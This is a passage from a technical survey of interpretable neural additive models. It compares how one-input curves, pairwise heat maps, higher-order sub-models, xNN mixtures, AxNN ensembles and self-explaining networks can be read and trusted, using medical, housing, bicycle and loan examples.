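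If the model receives age in whole years, a table of 83 numbers completely replaces the 6,401 weights, or 128,020 weights in an ensemble of twenty networks. An input such as income takes too many values for a table, but the output of a ReLU network is a curve made of straight segments joined at kinks. With one hidden layer of 64 units, the curve has at most 64 kinks, so a program can calculate them all and draw it exactly.

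The swapping argument holds for sub-models with any number of inputs, since two networks that always give the same output are interchangeable. Sub-models with one input are special because a person can look at the whole function.

Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the curves do not explain why the network learned them, and that they are not causal, so they don't predict what would happen if a doctor lowered a patient's blood pressure. The network's weights would not help with either question. In their intensive care model, the risk curve for the PF ratio, which measures how well a patient's lungs pass oxygen to the blood, drops suddenly at 332. Most patients had never had the ratio measured, and the dataset recorded the mean, 332, for all of them. Doctors often skip the measurement when a patient seems healthy in this respect, so a value of exactly 332 was a sign of good health. Someone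 who had traced the drop to particular hidden units would still have had to look at the data to find this out.

### Outside the data

The argument covers only the input values shown on the plot. Beyond them, the shape of the curve depends on the type of unit. A ReLU network continues in a straight line after its last kink, while a single layer of capped ExU units becomes flat. Suppose a ReLU model and an ExU model have the same risk curve for ages 18 to 90, rising by 0.05 a year at 90. By 110, the ReLU curve will have risen another point if it has no further kinks, while the ExU curve may have hardly risen.

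A modeller can see how a sub-model behaves outside the range of its training data without studying the weights. The sub-model accepts any number, so the modeller can plot its curve over every value the system will accept.

It is harder to tell whether a sub-model's curve can be trusted where data are sparse. In *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability*, Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan (2022) trained 100 neural additive models on the California house price data, changing only the random seed, and the curves diverged in sparse regions. Their standard deviation across the 100 models, averaged over all the inputs, was 0.99, while the models' typical error in predicting a price was only 0.57. Some of the axes extend very far (average occupancy goes beyond 1,200 people per household), so much of this disagreement probably concerns values that almost never occur. For a district with such a value,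 the input's contribution to the prediction depends largely on the random seed. The plot of any one model describes that model correctly, but readers also need the data density or the curves from several training runs to see how arbitrary the curve is.

### Jagged curves

A reader may not be able to tell what a finely jagged curve means, even though the plot is complete. Bouchiat and colleagues made a dataset of 1,000 noisy observations with four inputs, one of which had no effect on the output. The neural additive model fitted the noise, so it produced jumpy curves and gave the useless input an effect.

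A model's accuracy doesn't always show whether the jumps in its curves are real or noise. On the older intensive care data, the ExU and ReLU versions were equally accurate, but the ExU curves were jumpier. Some jumps have plausible causes. In the curve for systolic blood pressure, risk drops slightly after 175, 200 and 225, probably because doctors start more aggressive treatment at these levels. Agarwal and colleagues could not explain the dips in the curves for bilirubin near 35 and carbon dioxide at 37, and recommended investigating them further.

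When a sub-model's curve has many bumps, a description such as "risk rises with age" leaves out most of what the sub-model does, while a full table of values is exact but hard to take in. Explaining the weights would not help, because an account of hundreds of hidden units would be longer and harder to follow than the curve they produce. A simpler curve, or evidence about which bumps are real, would help the reader more.

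### Hundreds of inputs, and inputs without meaning

The intensive care model has 17 inputs, and its curves fit on one page. Radenovic and colleagues used one dataset with 2,000 inputs and another, of news articles, with 146,016, one for each word in the vocabulary. Reading the curves for the news dataset at ten seconds each would take about 400 hours. Each curve would still be easy to read, but nobody could claim to understand the model as a whole. Kishimoto and colleagues give this as one reason to limit the number of sub-models in advance, for example to 50 or 500.

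A single prediction can be much easier to explain than the whole model. According to Radenovic and colleagues, a typical article contains only about 150 of the words in the vocabulary. Every absent word has the value zero, so it adds the same amount to the score of every article that lacks it. One can add these constants to the intercept and then list only how much each of the 150 or so words present changes the score.

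Inputs that mean nothing to the reader are a worse problem. Agarwal and colleagues concede in a footnote that additive models are interpretable only if their inputs are. In the fraud dataset they use, most of the 30 inputs are unnamed mathematical combinations of original variables that the publishers withheld for confidentiality. A curve can show that fraud becomes more likely as the fourteenth combination falls, but that doesn't help a cardholder understand why the bank blocked their payment. Neural additive models also had their clearest advantage in AUC over boosting machines on this dataset.

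Sometimes the inputs have names but come from another network. To classify photographs of birds, Radenovic and colleagues first ran an image network that scores each photograph on 278 attributes, such as "striped wings" or "needle-shaped beak". The additive model reads only these scores. Its curves show how a high score for striped wings affects the prediction, but not why the image network gave a photograph that score. The curve would look the same even if the image network was responding to the branches behind the bird. The image network therefore needs its own explanation, but the sub-models that read its scores don't.

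### Curves mixed from shared functions

The bird classifier is a neural basis model, a variant that Radenovic and colleagues designed to save parameters. Instead of one network per input, it has a single network with one input and usually 100 outputs. Each output is a basis function $h_k$, and every input's curve is a different mixture of the same basis functions:

$$f_i(x_i) = \sum_{k=1}^{100} a_{ik}\, h_k(x_i)$$

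To compute the curve for income, the neural basis model feeds income through the shared network and weights the 100 results by the numbers $a_{ik}$ for income. It uses the same network for age, with different weights. A neural additive model and a neural basis model are about the same size when there are ten inputs. For the news articles, the additive model would need 984 million parameters, compared with 18 million for the basis model. The basis model was also slightly more accurate in every comparison.

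The curve for each input is still a function of that input alone, so the plot explains it as before. The mechanism, however, is now less informative about any one input. With just two basis functions, $h_1(x) = x$ and $h_2(x) = x^2$, the curve $x^2 - 2x$ has mixing weights −2 and 1. If the network had learned $x + x^2$ and $x^2$ instead, the same curve would have weights −2 and 3. Like the coefficients of whole sub-models, these weights depend on an arbitrary choice inside the network. Someone who explained all 100 basis functions would still have to work out what each mixture looks like, which a plot shows immediately.

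Sharing basis functions also makes the curves more stable. Over 100 training runs on the house price data, their average standard deviation was 0.20, a fifth of that of neural additive models. This makes the explanation more repeatable, but not necessarily more correct. Where an input has little data, the basis functions learn their shapes mostly from other values and other inputs, so the runs may agree because of the model's design rather than the evidence.

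### Uncertainty bands

Bouchiat and colleagues address the question of trust directly by drawing a band around each curve. Their model, LA-NAM, treats the weights as uncertain. Before training, each sub-model's weights have a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero. Training finds the best weights, and a Laplace approximation then places another bell-shaped distribution around them, which is narrow for weights that the data determine well and wide for the others. The last step converts uncertainty about weights into uncertainty about the curve:

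$$\mathrm{Var}[f_d(x)] = J_d(x)\, \Sigma_d\, J_d(x)^{\top}$$

The matrix $\Sigma_d$ describes the spread of the weights, and $J_d(x)$ measures how much the output at $x$ responds to a small change in each weight. The band extends two standard deviations on either side of the curve and widens where there are few patients. This happens in the risk curve for the anion gap (a measure of acid build-up in the blood) above 20 milliequivalents per litre.

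Each sub-model also learns how tightly to hold its weights near zero, which can completely flatten the curve of an unhelpful input. In the test with the useless input, LA-NAM gave that input no effect. On MIMIC-III, its curves were smoother than those of the ordinary neural additive model, and its area under the ROC curve was 79.6%, compared with 77.6%. An explanation of one patient's prediction can leave out every input whose band includes zero, which makes the list of inputs much shorter.

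LA-NAM calculates each sub-model's uncertainty band as if the other sub-models were fixed. Bouchiat and colleagues explain this choice with an example of two unknown numbers that must add up to roughly 20. If both can vary, either could be much higher as long as the other is lower, and in their setup each has a standard deviation of about 7. If one is fixed, the other has a standard deviation of about 1. They prefer the second calculation because they want each band to reflect the shape of its own curve, not constants that could be added to one curve and subtracted from another.

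That is reasonable for constants. But when inputs overlap, real effects can also shift from one curve to another, and the bands then look narrower than they should. In the intensive care model, the bicarbonate curve is flat, although low bicarbonate is a known danger sign. The anion gap is calculated partly from bicarbonate, and the whole risk appeared in the anion gap's curve instead. Retraining the model without the anion gap moved the risk to the bicarbonate curve.

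An ensemble's curves can mislead in a similar way. Bouchiat and colleagues found that ensembles of networks with ReLU or the similar GELU units tend to produce nearly identical curves, so close agreement may show only that the networks are alike. ExU units partly restored the variety, so they may still be useful in ensembles.

### Formulas instead of free curves

Another option is to forbid irregular curves, as Koike (2026) proposes in *BAM*. Most work on additive models tries to fit the data as closely as possible, and Koike argues that the resulting curves can be too complex to interpret or to check against what experts know. Koike's example is a boosting machine trained on data from 712 Titanic passengers, whose curves for age and fare are so irregular that the underlying trends are hard to see. Koike includes neural additive models, neural basis models and LA-NAM among the designs with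 free-form curves.

BAM, short for bivariate additive model, allows each sub-model only one peak or one valley. A sub-model has two input slots and learns which inputs to put in them. If both slots choose the same input, it becomes a function of one variable. In the simplest case, where the centre is the same for both slots, it is

$$f(x) = a\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-c)^2}{2s^2}\right)$$

with one value of $s$ to the left of the centre $c$ and another to the right. The network has become a formula with four numbers, and each has a meaning. Suppose that $a = -0.8$ and $c = 70$ for age, with $s = 10$ on the left and 20 on the right. The sub-model then lowers the score most at age 70, by 0.8, and lowers it by 0.49 at ages 60 and 90. A doctor could disagree with any of these numbers without seeing a plot.

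With 15 sub-models, BAM was slightly more accurate than the additive boosting machine on the Titanic data (an AUC of 0.869 versus 0.857) and less accurate on house prices (an error of 0.589 versus 0.550). BAM can also combine pairs of inputs, so these results are weak evidence about the accuracy of one-variable formulas. Training is sensitive to its starting point, so Koike ran it ten times and kept the run with the lowest training error. If several sub-models use the same input, a reader has to add their peaks and valleys to get that input's total effect.

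Restricting the shape of a curve can also hide flaws in the data. The narrow drop at 332 in the PF ratio curve revealed such a flaw, though it looked like the kind of irregularity that formulas are meant to prevent. A model that allowed only a few broad peaks would probably have smoothed it away. Free curves therefore seem better for finding problems during development, and formulas better for a finished model that outsiders have to check.

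Luber, Thielmann and Säfken (2023), in *Structural Neural Additive Models*, similarly argue that plotting a neural additive model's curves is not enough, because the hundreds of thousands of parameters behind them mean nothing. They instead build each curve from a few local bumps (splines), with a few hundred parameters in the whole model. Each parameter raises or lowers the curve in one place, or sets where a bump lies, and standard statistics can supply confidence bands and test whether an input has any effect. This helps someone who wants to draw conclusions about the world from the model, but it is less relevant to how the model makes its predictions, which the plot already shows.

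In *Projected Neural Additive Models as Universal Approximators*, Phan, Clayton and colleagues (2026) train free-form functions of one variable, then use symbolic regression to search for short formulas that fit them. Each formula only approximates the network it was fitted to, which is the situation Rudin warned about. But with one variable, anyone can plot the formula and the network together and see where they differ. Replacing the network with the formula in the model removes the discrepancy.

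### Reasons to open the network anyway

Barez and colleagues argue that mechanistic analysis can help show that a capability is absent, provide guarantees and detect hidden intentions, but these are weak reasons to analyze a sub-model that reads one number. If late payments must never lower a score by more than one point, the sub-model's curve shows whether they do. A curve drawn from sampled points could miss an extreme value between two of them, so a strict guarantee would need a calculation that uses the weights. A program can do that calculation without anybody understanding what the hidden units do. The curve also rules out a hidden intention, because it contains everything the sub-model can contribute.

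Repairing a sub-model doesn't require explaining it either. Agarwal and colleagues point out that anyone who finds a mistake in a curve can correct the model by redrawing the curve. To remove the drop at 332, a modeller could replace the sub-model with a table of its outputs and change the entries around that value. In a neural basis model, this would be safer than adjusting the shared network, which would also alter the curves of other inputs.

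A one-input sub-model therefore needs a behavioural explanation but not a mechanistic one. The curve alone is often not enough, because the reader also needs to know what the input measures, how much data supports each part of the curve, and what happens at every value the system will accept.

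## Sub-models that read several inputs

Bicycle rentals have two rush-hour peaks on working days, but on weekends and holidays demand is steady all afternoon. A sum of one-input curves cannot represent this difference because it has one curve for the hour and one value for each kind of day, so the kind of day can only shift the whole hourly curve up or down.

Four predictions are enough to detect such an interaction. Suppose a model predicts 450 rentals at 8 on a working day, 200 at noon on a working day, 100 at 8 on a Sunday and 350 at noon on a Sunday. Di Cecco (2026), in *The Quadrilateral Loss*, takes two examples $x$ and $\tilde x$, swaps input $i$ between them to get $x^{(i)}$ and $\tilde x^{(i)}$, and computes

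$$Q_i = f(x) - f(x^{(i)}) - f(\tilde x^{(i)}) + f(\tilde x)$$

If the two examples are the working day at 8 and the Sunday at noon, this gives 450 − 200 − 100 + 350 = 500. In a sum of one-input curves, each curve value would be added once and subtracted once, so the result would always be zero.

A model that needs interactions must therefore have some sub-models with two or more inputs, and these are harder to plot.

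### Pairs and their heat maps

GAMI-Net adds two-input sub-models to the one-input curves. Its score is

$$\mu + \sum_{j} h_j(x_j) + \sum_{(j,k)} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$$

Each $f_{jk}$ is a network with five hidden layers of 40 units and has 6,721 weights and biases. Yang and colleagues draw it as a heat map, with one input on each axis and colour showing the output. As with a curve, a reader who has the whole map learns nothing more about the predictions from the weights.

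Heat maps are harder to read than curves, though, partly because the data are spread more thinly. The bicycle dataset has 17,379 hourly records. If they were spread evenly, 100 intervals of one input would hold about 174 records each, but a 100-by-100 grid of two inputs would hold fewer than two per cell. Much of a heat map may therefore show the network's output where there are hardly any data.

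When sub-models read several inputs, the effect of one input is also spread across several sub-models. GAMI-Net's bicycle model has nine sub-models that read one input and 20 that read two. To find how demand changes between 8 and noon on a Sunday, a reader has to add the change along the hour curve, the change along the Sunday row of the map for hour and working day, and the matching change in every other map that includes the hour.

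GAMI-Net trains in three stages. It first trains the one-input sub-models alone and removes those that barely improve predictions on held-out data. In the second stage, it fits small decision trees for each candidate pair of inputs to the errors left by the remaining sub-models, and ranks the pairs by how well the trees fit. It then trains networks for the best pairs (at most 20) while keeping the one-input sub-models fixed, and removes the unhelpful networks. The last stage briefly trains all the surviving sub-models together, because removing some can bias the rest, and because the pair networks have only been trained with the one-input sub-models fixed.

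Three constraints are meant to keep GAMI-Net's result readable. One is sparsity, which removes unhelpful sub-models. Another is heredity, which allows a pair only if at least one of its two inputs has kept its own curve. With 50 inputs and five surviving curves, heredity reduces the candidates from 1,225 pairs to 235. However, it may exclude pairs whose inputs matter only in combination. If $x_3$ and $x_4$ are independent and centred on zero, their product has no average effect along either input, so GAMI-Net would probably drop both curves and never consider the pair. Yang and colleagues found no such loss on their real datasets, and the error on the bicycle data was the same with and without heredity.

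The third constraint, marginal clarity, penalizes a pair's heat map for including an effect that belongs in a single input's curve. It is needed because the same predictions can be divided between curves and heat maps in many ways. For each curve and each heat map that shares its input, the program multiplies the two outputs for every training example and averages the products. The penalty grows with the absolute value of this average and is zero when the two outputs are uncorrelated over the data. On a dataset about which bank customers will open a term deposit, strengthening the penalty from 0.0001 to 0.1 made the plots clearer, reducing the total overlap from 1.51 to 0.03, while barely changing the AUC (from 93.34% to 93.33%). At a strength of 1, the AUC fell to 91.85%.

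Using pairs of inputs improved accuracy a great deal on the bicycle data. A spline model with only one-input curves had a typical error of 100 rentals an hour, compared with 54 for GAMI-Net and 42 for XGBoost, which can combine all the inputs. GAMI-Net closed about 80% of the gap between the spline model and XGBoost, although some of the improvement may come from using networks instead of splines.

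### How many terms there could be

With $p$ inputs there are $p(p-1)/2$ possible pairs, and larger sets multiply much faster.

| Inputs | Pairs | Sets of three | Sets of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 210 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 19,600 | 230,300 |
| 200 | 19,900 | 1,313,400 | 64,684,950 |

At ten seconds per heat map, a reader would need under eight minutes for the 45 pairs among 10 inputs and about 55 hours for the 19,900 pairs among 200. Training also takes more time and memory as inputs are added. In *SCAN*, Park, Kim and Kim (2026) timed a neural additive model with a separate network for every pair. One pass through the training data took 0.59 seconds with 10 inputs and 98 seconds with 200. With 300 inputs, the model ran out of memory on a 24-gigabyte graphics card.

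One answer is to fix the number of pairs in advance, as Kishimoto and colleagues also do for one-input curves. They note that the method would work for three or more inputs too, but concede that this "compromises the interpretability". Yang and colleagues left out larger sets because they believe that such interactions are rarer than pairs and less straightforward to interpret. *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model* (2025) likewise reports that modellers usually include only low orders, so that the model stays easy to interpret. (The order of a sub-model is the number of inputs it reads.)

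### Three inputs and more

Enouen and Liu (2022), in *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection*, allow selected larger sets of inputs. They first train an ordinary network on all the inputs, then use Archipelago, a method for measuring interactions inside a black box, to score single inputs, pairs, triples and so on. The algorithm considers a larger set only if more than half of its subsets have already passed a threshold, which avoids scoring millions of candidates. The final model, SIAN, has a small network for each selected set and is trained on the data from scratch.

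The black box only helps to choose the terms, so its errors may lead to a poor choice, but the finished model's contributions are still exact. Di Cecco tracked interactions during training on four datasets and found that an interaction's strength in an unrestricted network hardly predicts whether the network keeps it once training penalises interactions. A ranking taken from an unrestricted network may therefore miss sets of inputs that a sparser model would need.

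On the bicycle data, the four strongest effects the algorithm found were hour, hour combined with working day, working day alone, and temperature. A reader could learn most of what matters from two plots, one for hour and working day together and one for temperature, because the effects they show explain 84% of the variance in rentals.

Plotting three inputs is much harder. Enouen and Liu tried it with a sub-model of Californian house prices that reads latitude, longitude and the population of a census block. They mapped three regions, each at a low and a high population. The maps show that population affects the network's output differently in Los Angeles and San Francisco than on the rural northern coast, where a high population goes with higher prices. To interpret this, they had to know how the census draws its blocks. Big cities have more and smaller blocks, so a block's population is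 a poor measure of how crowded the area is.

These maps also leave out every population between the two chosen values. If ten values are enough for each extra input, a three-input sub-model needs ten heat maps, a four-input one 100, and a five-input one 1,000. Each map would be exact, but nobody could see the whole function at once.

Network size isn't the reason. One SIAN sub-model with four inputs has 397 weights and biases, while each sub-model in the original neural additive model has 6,401 and needs only one plot.

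When a sub-model reads four inputs, only the list of inputs is still easy to read. A lender can use the list to check that the sub-model doesn't read an applicant's age, and the sub-model's contribution to each score is still exact. But if a sub-model of income, debt, late payments and years in work contributes −0.7 to an applicant's score, the applicant can't tell which of the four inputs lowered the score most or whether a higher income would help. Finding out takes further queries to the sub-model or a post-hoc method, as it would for any other black box.

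### What each order adds to accuracy

Enouen and Liu trained SIAN with different limits on the number of inputs per sub-model. The first five rows give mean squared error, where lower is better, and the last two give AUC, where higher is better.

| Dataset | 1 input | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 5 | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appliance energy use | 0.718 | 0.763 | 0.808 | 0.801 | 0.945 |
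| Bicycle rentals | 0.387 | 0.127 | 0.125 | 0.149 | 0.374 |
| California house prices | 0.378 | 0.302 | 0.278 | 0.272 | 0.283 |
| Wine quality | 0.551 | 0.497 | 0.497 | 0.484 | 0.495 |
| Year of a song | 0.860 | 0.842 | 0.831 | 0.821 | 0.791 |
| Deaths in intensive care | 0.848 | 0.855 | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.844 |
| Higgs boson detection | 0.771 | 0.795 | 0.798 | 0.802 | 0.823 |

On most of these datasets, adding pairs of inputs brings the largest improvement. The error on bicycle rentals falls by two thirds when the model includes pairs, barely changes with triples, and rises again with sets of up to five. For appliance energy, even pairs make the model worse. The ordinary network beats every version of SIAN only on the two largest datasets, songs and Higgs bosons, which suggests that those data contain interactions among more than five inputs.

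The gain from larger groups of inputs also depends on the kind of sub-model. When Enouen and Liu replaced the networks with differentiable decision trees, going from pairs to triples reduced the error on house prices by 21%, from 0.222 to 0.175. With networks, the same step reduced it by only 8%. They suspect that their networks learn functions too smooth to capture the sharp differences between neighbouring blocks in a city.

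*Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA model* (2025) argues that limiting sub-models to one or two inputs makes predictions worse when higher-order interactions matter. The results for SCAN suggest that the effect depends heavily on the dataset. In SCAN, every sub-model starts by reading all the inputs through weights that add up to 1. Training concentrates the weights on a few inputs, and the program then deletes every weight below 0.01, so nobody has to choose in advance how many inputs a sub-model reads.

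On Madelon, an artificial dataset with 500 inputs and many high-order interactions among a few of them, SCAN reached an AUC of 0.895. The explainable boosting machine, which was limited to pairs of inputs, reached 0.818, and XGBoost reached 0.894. On real data the differences were much smaller. SCAN's error on California house prices was 0.471, and the boosting machine's was 0.473. On wine quality, the boosting machine had a lower error than SCAN, 0.663 against 0.690.

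Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, trained models of bicycle rentals with sub-models of up to two, three and four inputs. Accuracy rose from 0.916 to 0.918 and then to 0.930. These gains can't be attributed to larger sub-models alone, because the limit on how many inputs the sub-models could link together also rose, from four to six. They set this limit to keep certified explanations feasible, having proved that interactions make such explanations much harder to compute. Their model with every possible pair and no such limit scored 0.923, higher than the restricted model with triples.

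A network may also learn interactions that barely improve its accuracy. Di Cecco trained a small ordinary network on California house prices and added a penalty on $Q_i^2$. A light penalty removed 91% of the measured interaction and raised the typical error from about 60,800 dollars to about 61,500. Removing nearly all of the interaction raised the error to about 68,600 dollars, so the last part mattered much more for accuracy.

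On many of these datasets, a model would lose little accuracy if it used only sub-models that can be plotted as curves or heat maps. It therefore makes sense to train the model with and without a sub-model that nobody can plot, and compare the results, before accepting it.

### Curves over mixtures of inputs

Another design keeps every curve easy to draw, however many inputs the sub-model reads. The explainable neural network, or xNN, by Vaughan and colleagues computes

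$$f(x) = \mu + \sum_{k} \gamma_k\, h_k(\beta_k \cdot x)$$

Here $\beta_k \cdot x$ is a weighted sum of all the inputs, $h_k$ is a network whose only input is this sum, and $\gamma_k$ is the sub-model's coefficient. Because the sum is a single number, one plot shows all of $h_k$. The horizontal axis is harder to interpret, however, because it shows a weighted sum instead of an income or an age. Vaughan and colleagues therefore print the weights $\beta_k$ next to each curve.

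Suppose one sub-model of the loan network reads 0.8 × income − 0.6 × debt, with both inputs in standard deviations from the average. An applicant with average debt and income one standard deviation above average is at 0.8 on the sub-model's axis. An applicant with average income and debt 1.33 standard deviations below average is also at 0.8, so the sub-model treats the two alike. One standard deviation of debt offsets 0.75 standard deviations of income. A lender might even find a name for the axis, such as "ability to repay", but this would be much harder with twelve inputs.

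The weights alone don't determine how much an input changes the score. If an input rises by $\delta$, the point on the axis moves by $\beta_{kj}\,\delta$, and the change in the score depends on the shape of the curve there. Where the curve is flat, more income doesn't change the score, and past a peak it lowers the score. The starting point depends on all the other inputs in the mixture, so income has no fixed effect in any sub-model.

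The curves can also be misleading one at a time. Vaughan and colleagues simulated data in which part of the output was the product of two inputs, $x_3 x_4$. A network of this kind can represent a product exactly, as the difference of two squares:

$$x_3 x_4 = \tfrac14 (x_3+x_4)^2 - \tfrac14 (x_3-x_4)^2$$

Two of the trained sub-models did just this. One had a U-shaped curve and the other an upside-down one.

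| $x_3$ | $x_4$ | First curve | Second curve | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Neither curve means much by itself, and a reader has to know the algebra to recognise the product. A heat map of $x_3$ and $x_4$ would have shown it immediately. Vaughan and colleagues also plot the effect of each input with the others held at zero. Here the plots for $x_3$ and $x_4$ are both flat, because anything multiplied by zero is zero, so someone who looked only at these plots would conclude that neither input matters.

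In another simulation, the true output was $e^{x_1}\sin(x_2)$. The network approximated it well with two curves, one over $-0.43x_1 + 0.33x_2$ and the other over $0.46x_1 + 0.34x_2$. Vaughan and colleagues call this model explainable because anyone can see which mixtures and curves it uses, but they admit that it doesn't recover how the data arose. They add that a user working with real data never knows how close the model has come to recovering this. The two curves describe the network's calculation, but they don't make it easy to say what happens when $x_1$ rises.

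Yang and colleagues point out that statisticians usually regard models of this kind as non-interpretable, and argue that only further constraints can change that. Their enhanced version adds three:

- Sparsity penalises the absolute size of the weights in each mixture, which pushes most of them towards zero.
- Orthogonality requires the weight vectors of different sub-models to be at right angles, so that no two sub-models read nearly the same mixture.
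- Smoothness penalises the squared second derivative of each curve, which discourages sharp bends.

Sparsity helps most with interpreting the axis. The squared weights of each mixture add up to 1. If a sparsity penalty also forces their absolute values to add up to 1, only one weight can differ from zero. The axis is then a single input again, and the model is an ordinary additive model. A weaker penalty might leave two or three inputs, which a person can still think about.

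Orthogonality keeps sub-models from using similar mixtures of inputs, but it doesn't make those mixtures meaningful. In one simulation with four true curves, the original design split a sine wave between two sub-models with similar mixtures, while the enhanced version recovered all four curves. But the directions $x_3+x_4$ and $x_3-x_4$ are already at right angles, so the constraint allows them, and the enhanced version still split products into pairs of U-shaped curves.

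The constraints can also reduce accuracy. In the simulation with four true curves, the two versions were equally accurate. On a more complicated function, with 10,000 training examples, the enhanced version had a mean squared error of 1.027 and the original 1.003. Noise accounts for 1.0 of each figure, so the enhanced version's avoidable error was nine times the original's (0.027 against 0.003), although both were small.

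The following year, Yang and colleagues designed GAMI-Net with sub-models that again read the original inputs, because the practical meaning of a weighted combination of inputs is usually hard to explain. This seems the better choice for readers whenever single-input curves and pairwise interactions are accurate enough.

### When every member reads everything

In some additive networks, no sub-model has any restriction on its inputs. AdaNet, an open-source tool from Google, builds a weighted sum of complete networks, one at a time. At each step it trains several candidates, adds the one that improves the whole ensemble the most, and freezes the earlier members. As Chen, Vaughan and colleagues (2020) describe in *Adaptive Explainable Neural Networks (AxNNs)*, it minimises

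$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Phi\Bigl(\sum_j w_j h_j(x_i),\, y_i\Bigr) + \sum_j \bigl(\lambda\, r(h_j) + \lambda_0\bigr)\,|w_j|$$

where $\Phi$ measures the prediction error, $h_j$ is a member, $w_j$ is its weight, and $r(h_j)$ measures how complex it is. The settings $\lambda$ and $\lambda_0$ control how strongly the tool penalises weights.

Suppose three such networks judge a loan application. Their outputs are −0.4, 0.1 and −0.3, and their weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The contributions are −0.20, +0.03 and −0.06, so the score is −0.23 and the lender refuses the loan. The contributions add up exactly to the score, but the applicant can't learn from "network 1 lowered your score by 0.20" how income, debt or late payments affected the decision, because all three networks read all three inputs. If each network read only one input, the applicant would know which input each contribution came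 from.

The weights don't reliably show which member is best, either. The penalty on weight is larger for a complex network, so a low weight may reflect the network's size. If two members give almost the same outputs, weight can shift from one to the other without changing the ensemble's predictions much. The weights also depend on the training method. Chen and colleagues compared stacking, in which each new member learns to predict the outcome itself, with boosting, in which it learns to correct the earlier members' errors. With stacking, the weights generally fell over the iterations when the members got stronger, while with boosting they usually stayed stable.

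The weights can still help an engineer decide which networks to keep or how much computing time to spend. But to explain a prediction to anyone else, the engineer would have to explain the networks themselves, and each is an ordinary black box.

Chen and colleagues avoid this by choosing members with a readable structure. Their adaptive explainable neural network, or AxNN, uses AdaNet's method in two stages. The first-stage members are made of one-input curves, and the second-stage members are xNNs, which fit what those curves miss. The result is still hard to read in this form. If there are 11 inputs and ten second-stage members with 20 curves each, the second stage has 200 curves and 2,200 mixture weights.

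AxNN therefore regroups the pieces by input. All the curves for income, from every first-stage member, add up to a single curve:

$$M(x_p) = \sum_{j} w_j\, g_{j,p}(x_p)$$

Chen and colleagues group the second-stage curves by which inputs have mixture weights above a threshold in magnitude, and they recommend a threshold of 0.15 to 0.3. In their example, a curve with weights (0.9, 0.9, 0.01) and another with (0.9, −0.9, 0.05) both count as interactions of the first two inputs, so they are added into one function that can be shown as a heat map. A reader never needs to see the weights of the individual curves. An ensemble of unrestricted networks has no parts that can be regrouped this way.

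The labels are only approximate, however. A third curve in the example has weights (0.08, 0.8, 0.8), and the method labels it with the second and third inputs. But the first input still moves the point on the axis. A rise of two standard deviations in that input moves the point by 0.16, a fifth as far as a rise of one standard deviation in the second input. If the curve is steep there, the effect may be noticeable, and the heat map will omit it. SCAN avoids this problem by deleting small weights from the model itself, so the remaining list of inputs is exact.

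The choice of threshold also affects which interactions a reader sees. One simulated function contained two interactions, one among inputs 4, 5 and 6 and the other among inputs 5, 6 and 7. AxNN returned a single interaction among all four inputs, which a single heat map cannot show. With a higher threshold, the leading interaction in the same network was the one among inputs 4, 5 and 6.

With stacking, AxNN explained 92.5% of the variance in the bicycle data, as much as a random forest and more than an ordinary network, which explained 86.7%. On the Higgs data, its AUC was 0.905, slightly below the ordinary network's 0.910.

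### A black box for what is left over

Some designers keep the readable terms and put everything else into one unrestricted network. Enouen and Liu describe models that first fit curves and pairs, then train a black-box network on the remaining error. The score is

$$f(x) = \text{readable terms} + r(x)$$

where $r$ reads all the inputs. Enouen and Liu object that this gives no insight into the higher-order interactions, and that $r$ can overfit like any other deep network.

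It can also make the plotted terms misleading. Suppose an applicant's readable terms add up to +0.3 and $r$ contributes −0.5. The lender refuses the loan, even though the terms it can explain favour approval overall. The late-payment curve also no longer shows the full effect of late payments, because changing them changes $r$ too. If the lender deletes a curve for race, the leftover network may still use race.

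How much this matters depends on how large $r$ can get. If $r$ always stays between −0.1 and 0.1, it can change the decision only for applicants whose readable score is within 0.1 of zero. In the earlier example, a clean record instead of two late payments would still raise the score by 1.2, give or take 0.2. A small average $r$ doesn't guarantee this, since $r$ could be close to zero for most applicants and −2 for a few.

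Training completes the readable model first, so that model still works without the leftover network $r$. A modeller can therefore measure how much $r$ helps by comparing accuracy on held-out data with and without it. If $r$ adds little accuracy, the simplest solution is to leave it out. If it adds a lot, the lender has to explain $r$ as it would any other deep network, at least for the applicants whose decisions $r$ changes.

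## Coefficients and parts that change with the input

Making the coefficients depend on the input also lets inputs interact. With fixed coefficients and one-input curves, a second late payment lowers every applicant's score by the same number of points. If the coefficients can vary, the loan network can penalise late payments heavily for someone with large debts and lightly for someone with none. The score is still a sum, so every prediction splits exactly into contributions. But the reader now has to understand both the sub-models and the network that computes their coefficients.

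### Self-explaining neural networks

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, begin with linear regression and loosen it in two steps. First, a network $\theta$ computes the coefficients from the whole input. Second, another network $h$ replaces the raw inputs with a few concepts, such as the pen strokes in a picture of a digit. The output is

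$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \theta_i(x)\, h_i(x)$$

where $h_i(x)$ measures how strongly concept $i$ is present and $\theta_i(x)$ is its coefficient for this particular input. The simplest choice is $h(x) = x$, which makes every input its own concept. Even then, they write, without further constraints the model is "surely no more interpretable than" any deep neural network.

It is easy to see why. Take any black box $F$, and set the coefficient of income to $F(x)$ divided by the applicant's income and every other coefficient to zero. The sum then equals $F(x)$ for everyone with an income, and income appears to be the only contribution. An applicant whom $F$ refuses because of late payments would be looking at an explanation that mentions only income. (Rescaling makes a fixed coefficient arbitrary by a constant factor, but here the factor can differ from one applicant to the next.)

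Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore reserve the name "self-explaining" for models that meet five conditions. The rule that combines the contributions must keep them separate, and the output must never fall when a contribution rises; plain addition satisfies both conditions. The coefficients must change little when the concepts change little. The concepts must be few and must mean something to people.

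### Keeping the coefficients stable

The condition on the coefficients is local. Around every input $x_0$ there must be a neighbourhood in which

$$\|\theta(x) - \theta(x_0)\| \le L\,\|h(x) - h(x_0)\|$$

for some number $L$, which may differ from place to place. Since this is hard to enforce directly, training instead adds a multiple of the following penalty to the loss:

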